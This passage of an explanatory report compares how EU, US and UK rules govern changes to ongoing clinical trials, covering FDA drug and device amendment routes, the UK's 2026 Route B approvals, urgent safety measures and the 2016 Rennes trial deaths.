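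The change would probably hurt the company later, when it applies to sell the drug, because the FDA can decide that the week-6 result is not good enough evidence. That risk gives sponsors a strong reason to be careful, but it protects participants less, since they may by then have spent months in a trial that can't support an approval.

A cautious sponsor can ask for the FDA's opinion by including specific questions in its amendment. One commenter on the 1983 proposal wanted the agency to answer such requests within 15 days. In its 1987 reply, the FDA declined to set a deadline and pointed out that sponsors did not need its approval, so the lack of a response should not in itself hold up a trial. That is legally correct, but less helpful to a company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on an endpoint that the agency may later reject.

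### Why the FDA chose not to make sponsors wait

In 1983, the FDA's existing rules already required sponsors to notify it before they started using a substantially modified protocol, but sponsors did not have to wait after giving notice. Sponsors had been labelling amendments so badly that reviewers often struggled to work out which protocol an amendment concerned. The FDA decided to keep the notification requirement without adding a waiting period, and to clarify that it wanted prompt notice only of changes that mattered to its own review and monitoring.

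The FDA had a separate reason for treating Phase 1 more lightly. Companies applied to sell only about 20% of the new chemical compounds they tested under an IND, so the agency saw little point in examining the scientific quality of early trials as if each drug were heading for the market. It hoped that researchers would innovate more if they could adjust these small trials as they learned from them, provided that participants stayed safe.

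The 1983 text could also be read as requiring IRB approval before the sponsor sent a change to the FDA. After several commenters objected, the agency allowed the two steps in either order. A sponsor can now submit the change while the IRB is still considering it, which saves time and gives FDA reviewers a chance to read it before it takes effect.

Another commenter asked why sponsors should have to report an extra safety test, since it could only help participants. The FDA replied that it had a duty to review significant changes independently, even those meant to make a trial safer, and that submitting an amendment did not delay the change. If every report meant weeks of waiting, the requirement would discourage sponsors from making safety improvements. Because reporting takes only some paperwork, the FDA can ask to see more changes without delaying the beneficial ones.

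### Is the speed worth the risk?

If the blood-pressure company wanted to double its dose, it could submit the amendment on a Monday, get IRB approval on Thursday, and start giving participants the higher dose on Friday. Three weeks later, an FDA toxicologist might notice that the animal studies do not support the new dose. The FDA would impose a hold, but some participants would already have taken too much of the drug for three weeks. In the EU, nobody would have taken the higher dose before the authorities approved it. But if the higher dose had been safe and more effective, EU participants might have waited 49 days for it, or 80 if the authorities had questions.

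A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that reviewers take the same number of days under either system and catch every flawed change. If sponsors have to wait, participants lose the benefit of each sound change for that period. If sponsors can proceed, participants suffer the harm from each flawed change for the same period. Let *p* be the share of changes that are flawed, *b* the daily benefit of a sound change and *h* the daily harm of a flawed one. Letting sponsors proceed is better on average if:

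(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*

If 5% of changes are flawed, the harm from a flawed change has to be less than 19 times the benefit of a sound one. An extra blood test easily meets this condition. A higher dose may not, because a day of liver damage can be far worse than a day of slightly high blood pressure, and the damage may be permanent. The calculation leaves out how sponsors behave, since they may take more care if a mistake could lead to a hold, and may make fewer useful changes if each one means a long wait. But it suggests that one rule is unlikely to suit both blood tests and doses.

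The risk also depends on how well the IRB can judge a change, since no other outside body has to approve it. In 1981, the FDA asked whether local IRBs could take over its review of some new INDs. It received more than 200 comments from hospitals, drug companies, review boards and others. According to the FDA, none of these groups favoured giving the boards sole responsibility, and most comments mentioned the boards' lack of expertise, especially in toxicology, chemistry and pharmacology. Boards may have improved since then, and a single amendment is easier to assess than a whole application, but a decision to double a dose may still depend on those subjects. Until the FDA reads the amendment, it is possible that no toxicologist outside the company has looked at it.

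The FDA could reduce this risk by reading dose increases first, and the rules on how amendments must be labelled make that easier. The sponsor knows when it can start a change, but section 312.30 sets no deadline for the agency to review it, so participants have no assurance of when that will happen.

### The device rule: approve, notify within five days, or report annually

By contrast, section 812.35, which covers trials of medical devices such as pacemakers and stents, requires a sponsor to get the FDA's approval for any change to the investigational plan unless an exception applies. The plan includes the protocol, the description of the device, the risk analysis, the monitoring procedures, the labelling and the consent materials. The FDA reviews requests within 30 days.

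Apart from emergencies, there are two exceptions. The sponsor can make some changes at once if it notifies the FDA within five working days, and it can wait until its annual report to disclose certain minor ones. Congress created the five-day route in 1997 to reduce the burden on device companies. According to the eCFR's *Supplemental applications*, the FDA last amended the section on 4 December 2025. The current version refers to a different part of the agency's device design rules, but the three routes are unchanged.

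A sponsor can use the five-day route for a protocol change only if the change does not affect any of the following:

- the validity of the data, or the balance of risk and benefit on which the FDA based its approval
- the scientific soundness of the plan
- the rights, safety or welfare of participants

The sponsor also needs "credible information" to support this conclusion. It has to document that the change does not significantly affect the study design or the planned statistical analysis, and that it does not affect participants' rights, safety or welfare. The evidence can include published research, an investigator's recommendation or data from the trial. The five days start when the sponsor tells an investigator to make the change.

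To be made without prior approval, a change to the device must not significantly alter its design or basic principles of operation, and it must respond to information the sponsor gathered during the investigation. A company that switched plastics purely to save money would therefore need approval first, even if the new plastic worked just as well.

FDA's guidance *Changes or Modifications During the Conduct of a Clinical Investigation* (2001) describes a similar case, in which a company wants to make a catheter from silicone instead of PVC. The company first analyses whether the new material creates any new type of risk. If it does, the company needs approval. If the material affects only known risks, such as those from a weak or stiff tube, the company tests for them. If the tests show that the company has dealt with all of these risks, it can make the change and send the notice.

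The guidance also gives examples for other parts of a trial:

| What changes | Approval first | Notice within five working days | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | A new primary endpoint for which nobody was collecting data, or a swap between primary and secondary endpoints | Dropping a secondary endpoint that has no clinical importance | Clarifying the objectives without changing the endpoints |
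| Participants | A larger or smaller sample | Excluding people who recently used another experimental device | |
| Follow-up | Stopping early for reasons other than safety | More frequent visits or longer follow-up | |
| Analysis | A different method of statistical estimation | Extra tests on samples already collected | |
| Device | A new principle of operation | A longer shelf life | A new name that implies no new use |
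| Consent materials | | | A clearer explanation of the risks |

The annual report doesn't cover changes to the protocol itself, so even a small one requires at least a notice.

The FDA's examples of changes that need approval include two common ways of rescuing a disappointing trial. In one, the sponsor swaps the primary and secondary endpoints because the primary one seems unlikely to meet the criteria for success. In the other, the sponsor narrows the trial to a subgroup where the device appears to work better, perhaps only by chance. The week-6 blood-pressure endpoint would clearly need approval under this rule if the pill were a device.

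The conditions are less strict than they look. The FDA generally accepts changes that increase safety, such as more frequent visits, even though they affect participants, so it seems to read "affect" as "affect for the worse". But it treats any increase in the number of participants or hospitals as affecting people's rights, safety or welfare, because more people would be exposed to an experimental device. A device company therefore has to wait for the FDA's approval before recruiting at one more hospital, even though a drug company can raise its dose without waiting. It is hard to think of a difference in risk that would justify treating them so differently.

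As in drug trials, the sponsor initially decides which route to use. The FDA reviews each notice within 30 days and normally does not reply. If it disagrees with the sponsor's choice, it can say that the change should have had approval, but it says it intends to do so only if the change could endanger patients or compromise the trial's scientific soundness or the validity of its data. The guidance bases this power on paragraph (a)(3)(v) of the rule. The current rule has no such paragraph, but the FDA could presumably rely on the general requirement for approval instead.

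In 2001, sponsors were using the five-day route less than the FDA had expected, and some were misusing it. One of the most common problems was that sponsors sent the notice before they had tested the change, and only described the tests they planned or promised to do them. The FDA reminded them that they had to finish the tests before making the change. A notice without results gave reviewers little to check, and doctors might already be using the altered device on patients by the time reviewers read it.

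## What did the UK change in 2026, and where do the three regimes disagree?

On 28 April 2026, the UK introduced a kind of approval that has no counterpart in the EU or US drug rules. The sponsor must wait for permission, as in the EU, but the medicines regulator can give it without assessing the change. The new system comes from *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, which rewrote much of the UK's 2004 law on drug trials. According to Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era*, requests to change older trials now fall under the new rules too.

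The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) authorises trials, and an ethics committee gives an opinion on them. For most newer trials, the sponsor sends both bodies a single application and receives one combined decision.

### Four classes of change

The UK has largely adopted the EU's vocabulary. In HRA's *Update to amendment terminology*, the Health Research Authority, which coordinates ethics review, explains that it has replaced "amendment" with "modification" to match European usage. There are now four classes:

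- A Route A substantial modification meets essentially the EU's test, a likely substantial impact on participants or the data. The sponsor needs approval first.
- A Route B substantial modification also needs approval first, but it meets a set of conditions under which the MHRA can skip its own assessment.
- A modification of an important detail does not significantly affect participants' safety or rights, but the authorities should know about it. The sponsor notifies them, and nobody reviews the notice.
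- A minor modification is anything else. The sponsor records it and hands over the record if the authorities ask for it in writing.

MHRA's *Modification types* (2026), a decision tree from June, has the sponsor first judge whether a change is likely to have a substantial impact. If so, the sponsor checks the Route B list, and a change that is not on it goes to Route A. If not, the sponsor checks a list of important details, and a change that is not on it is minor. An unlisted change therefore gets a full review if the sponsor judges it likely to have a substantial impact, but otherwise the authorities may never hear of it.

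The important details include a new trial title, the date the first participant joined and, on the same conditions as in the EU, an extension of the trial. A change of sponsor is also included. The HRA explains that the law no longer requires ethics committees to consider whether a sponsor is suitable. But the change is substantial if the new sponsor needs different insurance.

The two authorities' lists of important details differ slightly. The HRA's list includes a change of investigator, other than the chief investigator who leads the whole trial, at any site in a multi-centre trial. *Clinical trials for medicines*, the MHRA's main guidance on modifications, lists this change only for sites outside the National Health Service (NHS). Read literally, the MHRA's guidance would make a new investigator at an NHS hospital a minor change, which the MHRA probably did not intend.

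### How Route B works

To use Route B, the sponsor must have made reasonable enquiries and know of no new significant safety concern about the drug. The change must then meet one of three conditions. The first concerns approval by a foreign regulator. The second covers these changes to the protocol:

- a new primary objective
- new measurements for the primary endpoint
- a change in design that significantly affects the statistics
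- a new definition of the end of the trial
- a different number of safety contacts with participants, if the drug is authorised in the UK, the trial uses it as authorised, and the change does not respond to a new safety concern
- a change to the list of other medicines that participants may take
- the transfer of UK requirements from a separate document into the trial's global protocol, if safety reporting stays the same

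The third condition covers updates to the investigator's brochure or its equivalent for an authorised drug. New animal data can qualify if they do not require a safety change to the protocol. Evidence that a known side effect is more common than the sponsor thought can also qualify, provided the update adds no new side effects to the list of expected ones.

The entry on other medicines depends heavily on the word "new". When two people in the blood-pressure trial collapse after taking the pill with an antibiotic, the company can't use Route B to ban the combination, because it has just learned of a serious danger. But if the original protocol had banned a different antibiotic as a precaution, the company may have no new safety concern to declare when it later lifts that ban. That change therefore appears to qualify for Route B, even though it could expose participants to more risk.

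The sponsor submits the same documents as for Route A and states in the cover letter that it is using Route B. The authorities have 7 days to check that the application is complete. The MHRA then has 14 days to check whether the change meets the eligibility conditions. If it does, the MHRA normally sends what it calls an automatic approval, though it can choose to review the change in full. If the change doesn't qualify, the MHRA explains why and reviews it under Route A, unless the sponsor prefers to withdraw and get its fee back.

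The ethics committee follows the same procedure for both routes. If the change needs its opinion, the combined decision is due within 35 days of validation, and the sponsor has to wait for it. The MHRA may therefore approve a change by day 21 (7 + 14) while the sponsor waits until day 42 (7 + 35). Route B lets the sponsor make a change sooner only if the committee doesn't need to review it or finishes early. Under either route, if the authorities initially turn the change down and ask for more information, the sponsor has 60 days to reply and the authorities then have another 10 days to decide.

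Calling this approval "automatic" is also an overstatement. The law allows but doesn't require the MHRA to rely on the sponsor's statement "if it considers appropriate". The 14-day limit comes from the MHRA's guidance. The legal provisions on approving modifications mention only 35 days, and they require the authorities only to take "all reasonable steps" to meet that deadline. The MHRA's guidance makes clear that a sponsor can't go ahead just because it has heard nothing, although HRA's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026) might suggest otherwise, since it describes eligible changes as approved unless the regulator raises concerns within 14 days. In the EU, by contrast, a change can be tacitly approved if a country misses its deadline.

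A sponsor can't choose the slower Route A just to be cautious. If it submits a Route B change as Route A, the MHRA may declare the application invalid and make the sponsor start again. But when an application combines several changes, the whole application goes to Route A unless every change qualifies for Route B.

### What the pilot measured

The MHRA piloted Route B from 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026, before the law took effect. The MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications* (2026) reports 94 registrations, 53% from commercial sponsors, but only 26 applications. Applications took an average of 7 days to process, compared with a target of 14 and the usual limit of 35.

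These figures show that the MHRA could handle a small number of such changes quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether it was right to approve them. The MHRA did not publish how many applications it refused or moved to a full review, what kinds of change sponsors proposed, or whether any caused problems later. It also did not test automatic approval. The MHRA's *Route B substantial modification pilot*, which set out the terms, told sponsors that the automatic process would not apply and that the agency would contact them with a decision on each application.

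The pilot's stated aims were to save sponsors time and to let expert assessors concentrate on riskier trials. That focus could improve safety overall, even if Route B occasionally lets a poor change through. To judge whether it does, we would need to know how many hours the assessors saved and how often a full review would have found something wrong.

### Relying on another regulator

A change can also qualify for Route B if a regulator in the EU, the wider European Economic Area (EEA) or the US has already approved it. The trial must not be the first in which people take the drug. The sponsor must submit the same documents it submitted abroad, with nothing specific to the UK, so a change to the drug's labels can't use Route B.

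This condition can apply to any kind of change. A higher dose is not on the list of protocol changes, so it would normally go to Route A. But if an EU country has approved it, and the sponsor knows of no new significant safety concern, it can go to Route B. The reasoning is easy to follow in that case, because assessors in that country have examined the evidence for the new dose.

American approval is harder to identify because the FDA does not normally approve changes to drug trials. In its guidance, the MHRA accepts confirmation that 30 days have passed without a clinical hold, the FDA's order to stop or delay a trial. In its eligibility list, *Route B substantial modifications in Modifying a Clinical Trial Approval* (2026), published on the day the law took effect, the MHRA instead asks sponsors to confirm that the "required waiting period" has ended without objections. UCSF's *Protocol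 Amendments*, advice to researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, confirms that there is no waiting period for a change to an existing protocol. The MHRA seems to have taken the 30 days from the rule for a new IND, the application to begin testing a drug on people.

The FDA's silence may also mean less than the MHRA assumes. The FDA has no deadline for reading an amendment, so 30 days without a hold could mean that its toxicologists found the dose acceptable or that they had not yet looked at it. If the MHRA relied on that silence, a higher dose could reach British participants without a toxicologist at either agency having assessed it. An American review board would have considered the change, as would a British ethics committee where its opinion is needed, and the MHRA could still have chosen a full review. But the law requires the foreign authority to have "reviewed and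 approved" the change, and it is debatable whether silence meets that test.

A company that wants to make the change in both countries at once saves no time by relying on the US. It would have to wait 30 days after writing to the FDA and then up to 42 more for the combined UK decision, or up to 72 in total. If it applied to the UK under Route A on the first day, it would have a decision by day 42. The condition is more useful to a sponsor that has already changed its trial in the US and wants to make the same change at its British sites.

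### The same five changes in three places

Suppose that the blood-pressure company is running a Phase 3 trial in the EU, the US and the UK, and that its pill is not yet authorised anywhere. The table shows how it would handle five changes:

| Change | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| New primary endpoint | Approval first, and possibly a new trial | Submit to the FDA and get review board approval, then start | Approval first, usually by Route A, but by Route B if it counts only as a new measurement |
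| Higher dose | Approval first | Submit to the FDA and get review board approval, then start | Approval first, by Route A, or by Route B if a regulator in the EU, EEA or US has accepted it |
| Extra trial site | Approval first | Review board approval, then tell the FDA within 30 days of adding the investigator | Notify, if there are no additional documents to submit |
| Dropped safety visit | Approval first | Submit to the FDA and get review board approval, then start | Approval first, by Route A (Route B would be possible for an authorised drug used as authorised) |
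| Corrected typing error | Record, and include in the next application | Review board approval, but probably no notice to the FDA | Record |

None of the three regimes is strictest on every kind of change. The US lets the company raise its dose without waiting for the FDA, but requires outside approval even to correct a typing error. *IRB Review of Changes to Previously Approved Research*, published by Advarra, a company that runs review boards, gives a site's new telephone number as an example of a change that a board must approve before it takes effect. One person can approve a change that small, so the burden is light, but the EU and the UK don't require approval for such changes.

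The EU and the UK differ most clearly on adding a trial site. An EU country assesses whether each new hospital is suitable. In the UK, the sponsor describes in its first application how it will choose sites and train investigators, and the ethics committee reviews those arrangements. The sponsor can then add a hospital by giving notice, but needs approval to change the arrangements significantly. The UK approach avoids a review of each added hospital and works well if sponsors follow their own procedures. The EU approach gives a reviewer the chance to notice problems at a particular hospital, such as the lack of a suitable laboratory.

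In the UK, the route for the company executive's proposal to measure blood pressure at week 6 instead of week 12 depends on whether it is a new primary endpoint or a new measurement of the old one. The HRA classes a change of endpoint as substantial if it is likely to have a significant impact on safety or scientific value. Such a change is not on the Route B list, so the decision tree leads to Route A. But "new measurements for the primary endpoint" are on the list. The executive could argue that the proposal is a new measurement, or that it is a change in design that affects the statistics, which is also on the list. None of the Route B conditions concerns whether the company has already seen the results.

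In the EU, a new way of measuring the primary endpoint gets the same full assessment as a new endpoint. The MHRA could choose a full review for such a change, but only if its staff noticed the problem while checking eligibility.

### A new objective can mean a new trial or a quick approval

The regimes disagree most sharply about changes to a trial's primary objective, the main question it is meant to answer. The European Commission considers a trial with a new primary objective to be a completely new trial. Its guidance is inconsistent about new primary endpoints, but nothing in its table of modifications contradicts its position on new objectives. In the UK, a change to the primary objective is the first item on the list of protocol changes that the MHRA can approve without assessment.

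The conflict is narrower in practice than it looks. If the company wanted its trial to show whether the pill prevents strokes, it would also need to keep people on the pill for years, because twelve weeks would be far too short. Longer treatment is not on the Route B list, and every change in an application must qualify for Route B, so the MHRA would assess the whole package under Route A. The MHRA might not accept the package as a modification at all, since it also tells sponsors in its guidance to apply for a new trial if they have altered the original one too much. Unlike the Commission, it gives no examples of where that limit lies.

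The three regimes still disagree when a trial's question changes but its treatment does not. Suppose the hospitals already test participants' kidneys at every visit, and the company decides that the trial's main purpose should be finding out whether the pill protects kidneys. Participants would take the same pills and have the same tests as before. In the EU, the company would have to submit a complete new dossier. In the UK, it could apply under Route B and expect a decision within 42 days. In the US, it could make the change as soon as it had submitted it and the review board had approved it. The result might be a new trial in the EU and a modified one in the UK, and statisticians would have to decide whether they could combine the two.

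The British rule makes sense if the main aim is to protect participants from new danger. Someone who agreed to take the pill for 12 weeks faces the same physical risks whichever question the company is asking, and MHRA assessors may do more good by spending their time on a dose increase. The European rule is better suited to checking whether the original risks are still justified. Reviewers accepted those risks for the sake of an answer about blood pressure, and they may not be worth taking for an answer about kidneys, particularly if the trial has too few people with kidney disease to provide one. Reviewing the whole trial lets reviewers reconsider, but it is a heavy requirement for a modest change of objective and may discourage sponsors from making sensible changes.

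The FDA can let the company proceed partly because it will examine the evidence again if the company applies to sell the pill. The same is true of the MHRA for many commercial trials. But 47% of registrations in the Route B pilot came from non-commercial sponsors. When a university compares two medicines that doctors already prescribe, it may have nothing to sell, and its results can influence treatment without a medicines regulator examining them. If the university changes its primary objective under Route B, the ethics committee may be the only outside body that considers whether the trial can still answer its question. UK law requires the committee's members to have, between them, the experience to evaluate the science, but it does not require a statistician.

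## When may a sponsor act first and seek approval afterwards?

The EU, the US and the UK all allow urgent safety measures, but their rules differ on what counts as a danger, whether the sponsor is required or only permitted to act, and how soon it must report the measures.

### Three definitions of an emergency

Article 54 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* applies when an "unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the benefit-risk balance". FDA's *IND Application Reporting* describes the American exception as covering a change intended to eliminate "an apparent immediate hazard" to participants. In the UK, *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* allow urgent measures against "any immediate hazard" to participants' health or safety.

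The dangerous interaction between the blood-pressure pill and the antibiotic meets all three tests. Other cases are harder.

The EU test depends on the balance between benefits and risks, so a loss of benefit can be enough to meet it. *Reporting requirements for ongoing clinical trials after approval*, from Norway's medicines agency (DMP), gives a drug's lack of effectiveness as an example of an event that affects the balance. If an experimental antibiotic for a serious infection turns out not to work, the drug itself may be harmless, but the people taking it are going without one that works. Another of the agency's examples is an animal study showing that the drug causes cancer. Any tumours in humans might take years to appear, so it is debatable whether they are an "immediate" hazard under the American or British wording. A sponsor could reasonably argue that the hazard is immediate because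 every further dose adds to the risk, but it would not need to make that argument in the EU.

The EU test is harder to meet in another respect, because the event must be "likely" to have a serious effect on the benefit-risk balance. The American test requires only an "apparent" hazard, and the British wording sets no level of probability. After one unexplained collapse, a sponsor may have an apparent hazard well before it can say that the balance has probably changed. EU law lets a sponsor interrupt a trial without prior approval, so the difference matters less if the sponsor only wants to stop giving the drug than if it wants to continue with a lower dose or an additional medicine.

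In the EU, the event must also be "unexpected". Liver damage in 2% of participants is not unexpected if the protocol predicted that rate. EMA's *Reporting safety information on clinical trials* gives an unforeseen rise in the frequency of a known serious reaction as an example of an unexpected event. The same page does not count individual reactions that are both serious and unexpected as "unexpected events", because sponsors report those to a different database. If that exclusion also applied to Article 54, a sponsor could not rely on the article after an unforeseen death. This can't be the intention, and the exclusion presumably exists only to prevent double reporting.

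The most important difference may be whether the sponsor has to act. Under the American and British rules, the sponsor "may" act before getting approval. Under Article 54, the sponsor and the investigator "shall" take appropriate measures, so a European sponsor that recognises a serious danger and waits for permission is breaking the law. British and American sponsors have a general responsibility for participants' safety and would struggle to defend waiting in such a case, but the exception itself does not oblige them to act.

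### Whom to tell, and by when

| | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Notice through CTIS, without undue delay and within 7 days of the measures | Protocol amendment to the FDA and notice to the review board, with no fixed number of days | Call to the MHRA, ideally within 24 hours and at most 3 days after the measures |
| Written notice | The same notice | The same amendment | Within 7 days of the measures |
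| Approval afterwards | Substantial modification, if the change requires one | None from the FDA | Substantial modification, submitted within 2 weeks of first telling the MHRA |

The American exception saves less time than the others, since drug sponsors don't wait for the FDA's approval anyway. It lets them make the change before they have sent the amendment and before the review board has agreed. They must notify the FDA "subsequently", which gives a careless sponsor a lot of room to delay.

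In the EU, Article 54 leaves the chapter on substantial modifications in force, so the sponsor still needs approval to keep a substantial change. It may have to wait to apply if the authorities are still assessing an earlier application. *Urgent safety measures*, by CCMO, the Dutch committee that oversees medical research, explains that the sponsor should take the measure and notify the authorities during that assessment. It can apply for the modification once they have finished or it has withdrawn the earlier application. The wait therefore doesn't delay protection, but an urgent measure can remain in place for months before anyone formally approves it.

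The UK has the most detailed procedure, but sources differ on how soon a sponsor must first call the MHRA. *Safety in Clinical Trials*, an article by MHRA and Health Research Authority staff (Budwal-Jagait, Lee and colleagues), said before the 2026 reform that sponsors would still have to make contact within 24 hours. The Clinical Trials Toolkit, a British guide for researchers, gives the same limit under the old rules. But the MHRA's guidance for the new regime sets the limit at three days and describes 24 hours as ideal. A sponsor that calls on the second day is therefore within the current guidance, though it would be wise to have a reason for the delay.

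During the call, an assessor asks about the danger, the measures and the reasons for them. The assessor also asks how many people are affected, what the sponsor has done in other countries, and which other trials use the same drug, including any the caller knows of that are run by other sponsors. Asking about other sponsors' trials could protect people the caller has no power to help. According to the HRA, the sponsor doesn't have to telephone the ethics committee as well.

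The sponsor must send written notice afterwards even if it has informally agreed with the assessor that the measure was not urgent. Until April 2026, sponsors had three days to send it. HRA's *Safety reporting* gives the new limit as seven calendar days. Budwal-Jagait and colleagues explain that participants are already protected by the time the sponsor writes, so the sponsor can use the extra days to collect data that will help the regulator judge the measure. The longer limit also matches the EU's. Some trials may still have a three-day limit in December 2026, because under MHRA's *Clinical trials regulations transitional arrangements* sponsors of older trials could keep the previous safety rules until their first annual safety report after the reform.

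Under the HRA's *Safety and progress reports (CTIMPs) procedural table*, the sponsor, its legal representative or the chief investigator normally makes the report, but in exceptional cases the lead investigator at a single hospital can do it. This exception is sensible because the doctor who acts first may be unable to reach the sponsor outside working hours.

If the MHRA agrees that the measure was urgent, the sponsor submits a substantial modification that covers only that measure. The modification is due within two weeks of the first call, however long the MHRA takes to agree. Suppose the blood-pressure company bans the antibiotic on 1 June, calls the MHRA the next day and sends its written notice on 8 June. Its modification is due by 16 June, which could leave it very little time if the MHRA has questions about the notice. The company can ask for a later date, but should do so during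 the first call or a follow-up call.

### What if the regulator disagrees?

The MHRA may decide that the measure was not an urgent safety measure. It says only in its guidance that it will then confirm whether the sponsor needs to do anything further. If the change was minor, the sponsor may not need to do anything. If it was substantial, the sponsor has altered the trial without the required approval, and would presumably have to reverse the change or apply for approval in the normal way.

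In a bad case, the sponsor may also have committed a "serious breach", which UK law defines as one likely to have a significant effect on participants' safety or the trial's scientific value. The sponsor must report it within seven days of learning of it. A sponsor that stopped a treatment for a day because of a false alarm probably would not qualify. A sponsor that excluded a third of its participants might, because the exclusion could ruin the trial's scientific value.

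Article 54 has no separate step for EU regulators to confirm that a measure was urgent. They receive the notice and can use their ordinary powers if they object, just as the FDA can impose a clinical hold.

The MHRA does not threaten an automatic penalty for a mistaken alarm. This seems right, because a sponsor has to decide with incomplete information, and some reasonable decisions will later look unnecessary. The MHRA is stricter about reporting, and failing to report an urgent measure may itself count as a serious breach, however justified the measure was.

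### Stopping is easier than restarting

Often the simplest protective measure is to stop the trial or part of it. EU law defines a "temporary halt" as an interruption that the protocol does not provide for, where the sponsor intends to resume. It can cover the whole trial or only one activity, such as recruitment. Under Article 38, a sponsor that halts a trial because the benefit-risk balance may have changed has to notify the countries concerned within 15 days. The European Commission explains that if the halt is also an urgent safety measure, the sponsor must still give notice of the measure within seven days.

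Restarting after such a halt requires a substantial modification. The sponsor has to submit the conclusions of its investigation, any measures to reduce the risk, and a new assessment of benefits and risks. The Commission applies this requirement to halts over safety, lack of efficacy or a defect in the drug. If the trial stopped because the manufacturer ran out of the drug, the sponsor can restart it and tell the authorities within 15 days.

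The rules treat stopping and restarting differently because a halt usually reduces participants' exposure to the danger, while a restart brings it back. By halting, the sponsor also acknowledges that the benefit-risk balance the authorities accepted may be wrong. If it could resume on its own authority, it could persuade itself within days that the scare was a coincidence and start dosing again. Stopping can also harm participants, because they may lose a treatment that was working and some drugs are dangerous to give up suddenly, so the sponsor still has to look after them during the halt.

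In the EU, if a sponsor halts a trial and does not resume it within two years, the trial normally counts as finished, although the sponsor can apply before then for a later restart date. The UK has no fixed limit, but the MHRA and the ethics committee consider how long the halt has lasted when they decide whether to allow a restart.

The MHRA also allows a lesser step, the "pause", in which a sponsor stops a trial while it investigates whether a halt is necessary. The sponsor does not have to notify the MHRA, and can restart without permission if it concludes that no halt was needed. Without this option, a sponsor might hesitate to stop for a day over a blood result that could be a laboratory error. But the pause also lets the sponsor decide alone that the danger was not real, which the rule on restarting is supposed to prevent. As a safeguard, the MHRA requires the investigation to take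 place "without delay", though it does not give a number of days.

### Rennes, January 2016

The first human trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 shows what can happen when the people running a trial do not stop it. The Portuguese company Bial sponsored the trial, and the French research company Biotrial ran it in Rennes. The participants were healthy volunteers, who could expect no medical benefit.

D'Autume and Duhamel (2016), two inspectors from France's social affairs inspectorate, investigated and reconstructed the events in *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation*. Four groups had already taken repeated daily doses of up to 20 mg without a reported serious reaction. On Wednesday 6 January, a fifth group of eight people began a ten-day course, six on 50 mg of the drug and two on placebo.

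- **Sunday 10 January.** One volunteer had mild symptoms in the morning, which passed. At about 18:30, other volunteers told a member of staff that he was unwell, and a doctor found alarming signs. At 20:23, Biotrial's on-call investigator asked for his transfer to the university hospital, which registered him at 21:28. Biotrial's transfer letter mentioned a possible link with the drug.
- **Sunday night.** According to Biotrial's duty doctor, the hospital raised the possibility of sending the man back if his brain scan was normal. The doctor refused, because Biotrial could not monitor him properly.
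- **Monday 11 January.** At 05:12, the man scored 14 on the Glasgow coma scale, where 15 means fully alert. By 09:56 his score had fallen to 8, a level doctors usually treat as coma. In between, from 08:00, Biotrial gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose. It telephoned the hospital for news at about 09:00. That afternoon, Bial and Biotrial agreed to suspend dosing.
- **Wednesday 13 to Friday 15 January.** The hospital admitted the other five volunteers who had taken the drug. Four had serious neurological symptoms, and the fifth had none.
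- **Thursday 14 January.** Biotrial formally notified the French medicines regulator. The inspectors' table of messages also lists an email from the day before, which mentioned the decision to stop the trial, but they treat the 14th as the date of notification.

The first volunteer died a few days after his admission.

D'Autume and Duhamel identified three major failings. Biotrial had not asked about the man's condition before giving the next dose, and so had not suspended dosing. It had not told the other volunteers what had happened or asked whether they still consented. And the companies had not promptly told the regulator. The inspectors had little criticism of the man's care before he went to hospital.

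Biotrial disputed the findings. It argued that no specific rule required it to seek news from the hospital, and that the hospital's doctors had a duty to keep it informed. It also said that no significant new medical information was available at 08:00. The inspectors replied that Biotrial could have had the information if it had asked. Biotrial had raised the possible link with the drug, and its duty to protect the remaining volunteers did not depend on someone else calling it. The inspectors' argument seems better, particularly as a call to the hospital would have taken a few minutes.

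The staff's explanations suggest that nobody weighed the danger and decided to take the risk. They said they had expected the man to come back and that the hospital had not called. One comment was that "nobody asked the question". Biotrial had many written procedures, but the inspectors found none for this situation. The protocol provided for suspending dose increases if at least half of a group had severe reactions, but it set no conditions for stopping doses within a group.

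It is unclear how much stopping the drug on Monday morning would have helped. The five other volunteers on the drug had already taken five doses each, and the inspectors did not establish that the sixth dose caused their injuries. An urgent safety measure can include closer monitoring as well as stopping or reducing doses. The inspectors also criticised the companies for what happened after the suspension. Biotrial did not closely monitor the remaining volunteers with repeated, thorough neurological examinations, even though the first man was already gravely ill.

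Biotrial defended the late notice by describing the suspension as a simple "precaution" rather than a safety measure, because nobody had yet established that the drug was responsible. On that view, it could use the seven-day limit for reporting a life-threatening reaction. The inspectors concluded that there was already strong reason to suspect the drug, and that the suspension was a safety measure the regulator should have heard about without delay. A prompt warning could have allowed the regulator to protect people in trials of similar drugs.

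They also admitted that the French rules were vague. Some provisions required notice "without delay", others set limits of 7 or 15 days, and none gave a clear deadline for reporting a new safety fact. Bial and Biotrial had also not clearly settled which of them should report. The inspectors did not think the failings justified suspending Biotrial's authorisation as a precaution, according to the government's answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale. But they made keeping the authorisation conditional on a rapid plan of action.

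Article 54 did not yet apply in 2016. If it had, the suspension would have had to be notified by Monday 18 January, so a notice on Thursday the 14th would have been in time. The 14th would also have been the last permitted day for the first call under the current British guidance. Biotrial might still have failed the EU's requirement to act "without undue delay". But no reporting deadline of several days could have influenced the most important decision, which came at 08:00 on Monday the 11th, about twelve hours after Biotrial had asked for the man's transfer.

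### The pandemic, when the danger was the journey

In March 2020, travelling to the hospital became the main new danger for many trial participants. That month, the FDA issued guidance that let sponsors change their trials to limit exposure to COVID-19 before getting review board approval or filing an amendment, provided they reported the changes afterwards. European guidance also referred sponsors to urgent safety measures. Trial staff replaced visits with phone or video calls and sent drugs to participants' homes.

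The exception suited these changes reasonably well. A clinic visit that was worth the risk in January might not have been in April, even though nothing about the drug had changed. But the pandemic also disrupted trials in ways that had little to do with protecting participants from an immediate hazard. A hospital might move its research nurses to other wards, or a laboratory might close. If a participant then missed a blood test, the sponsor had departed from the protocol because it was unable to follow it, rather than as a safety measure.

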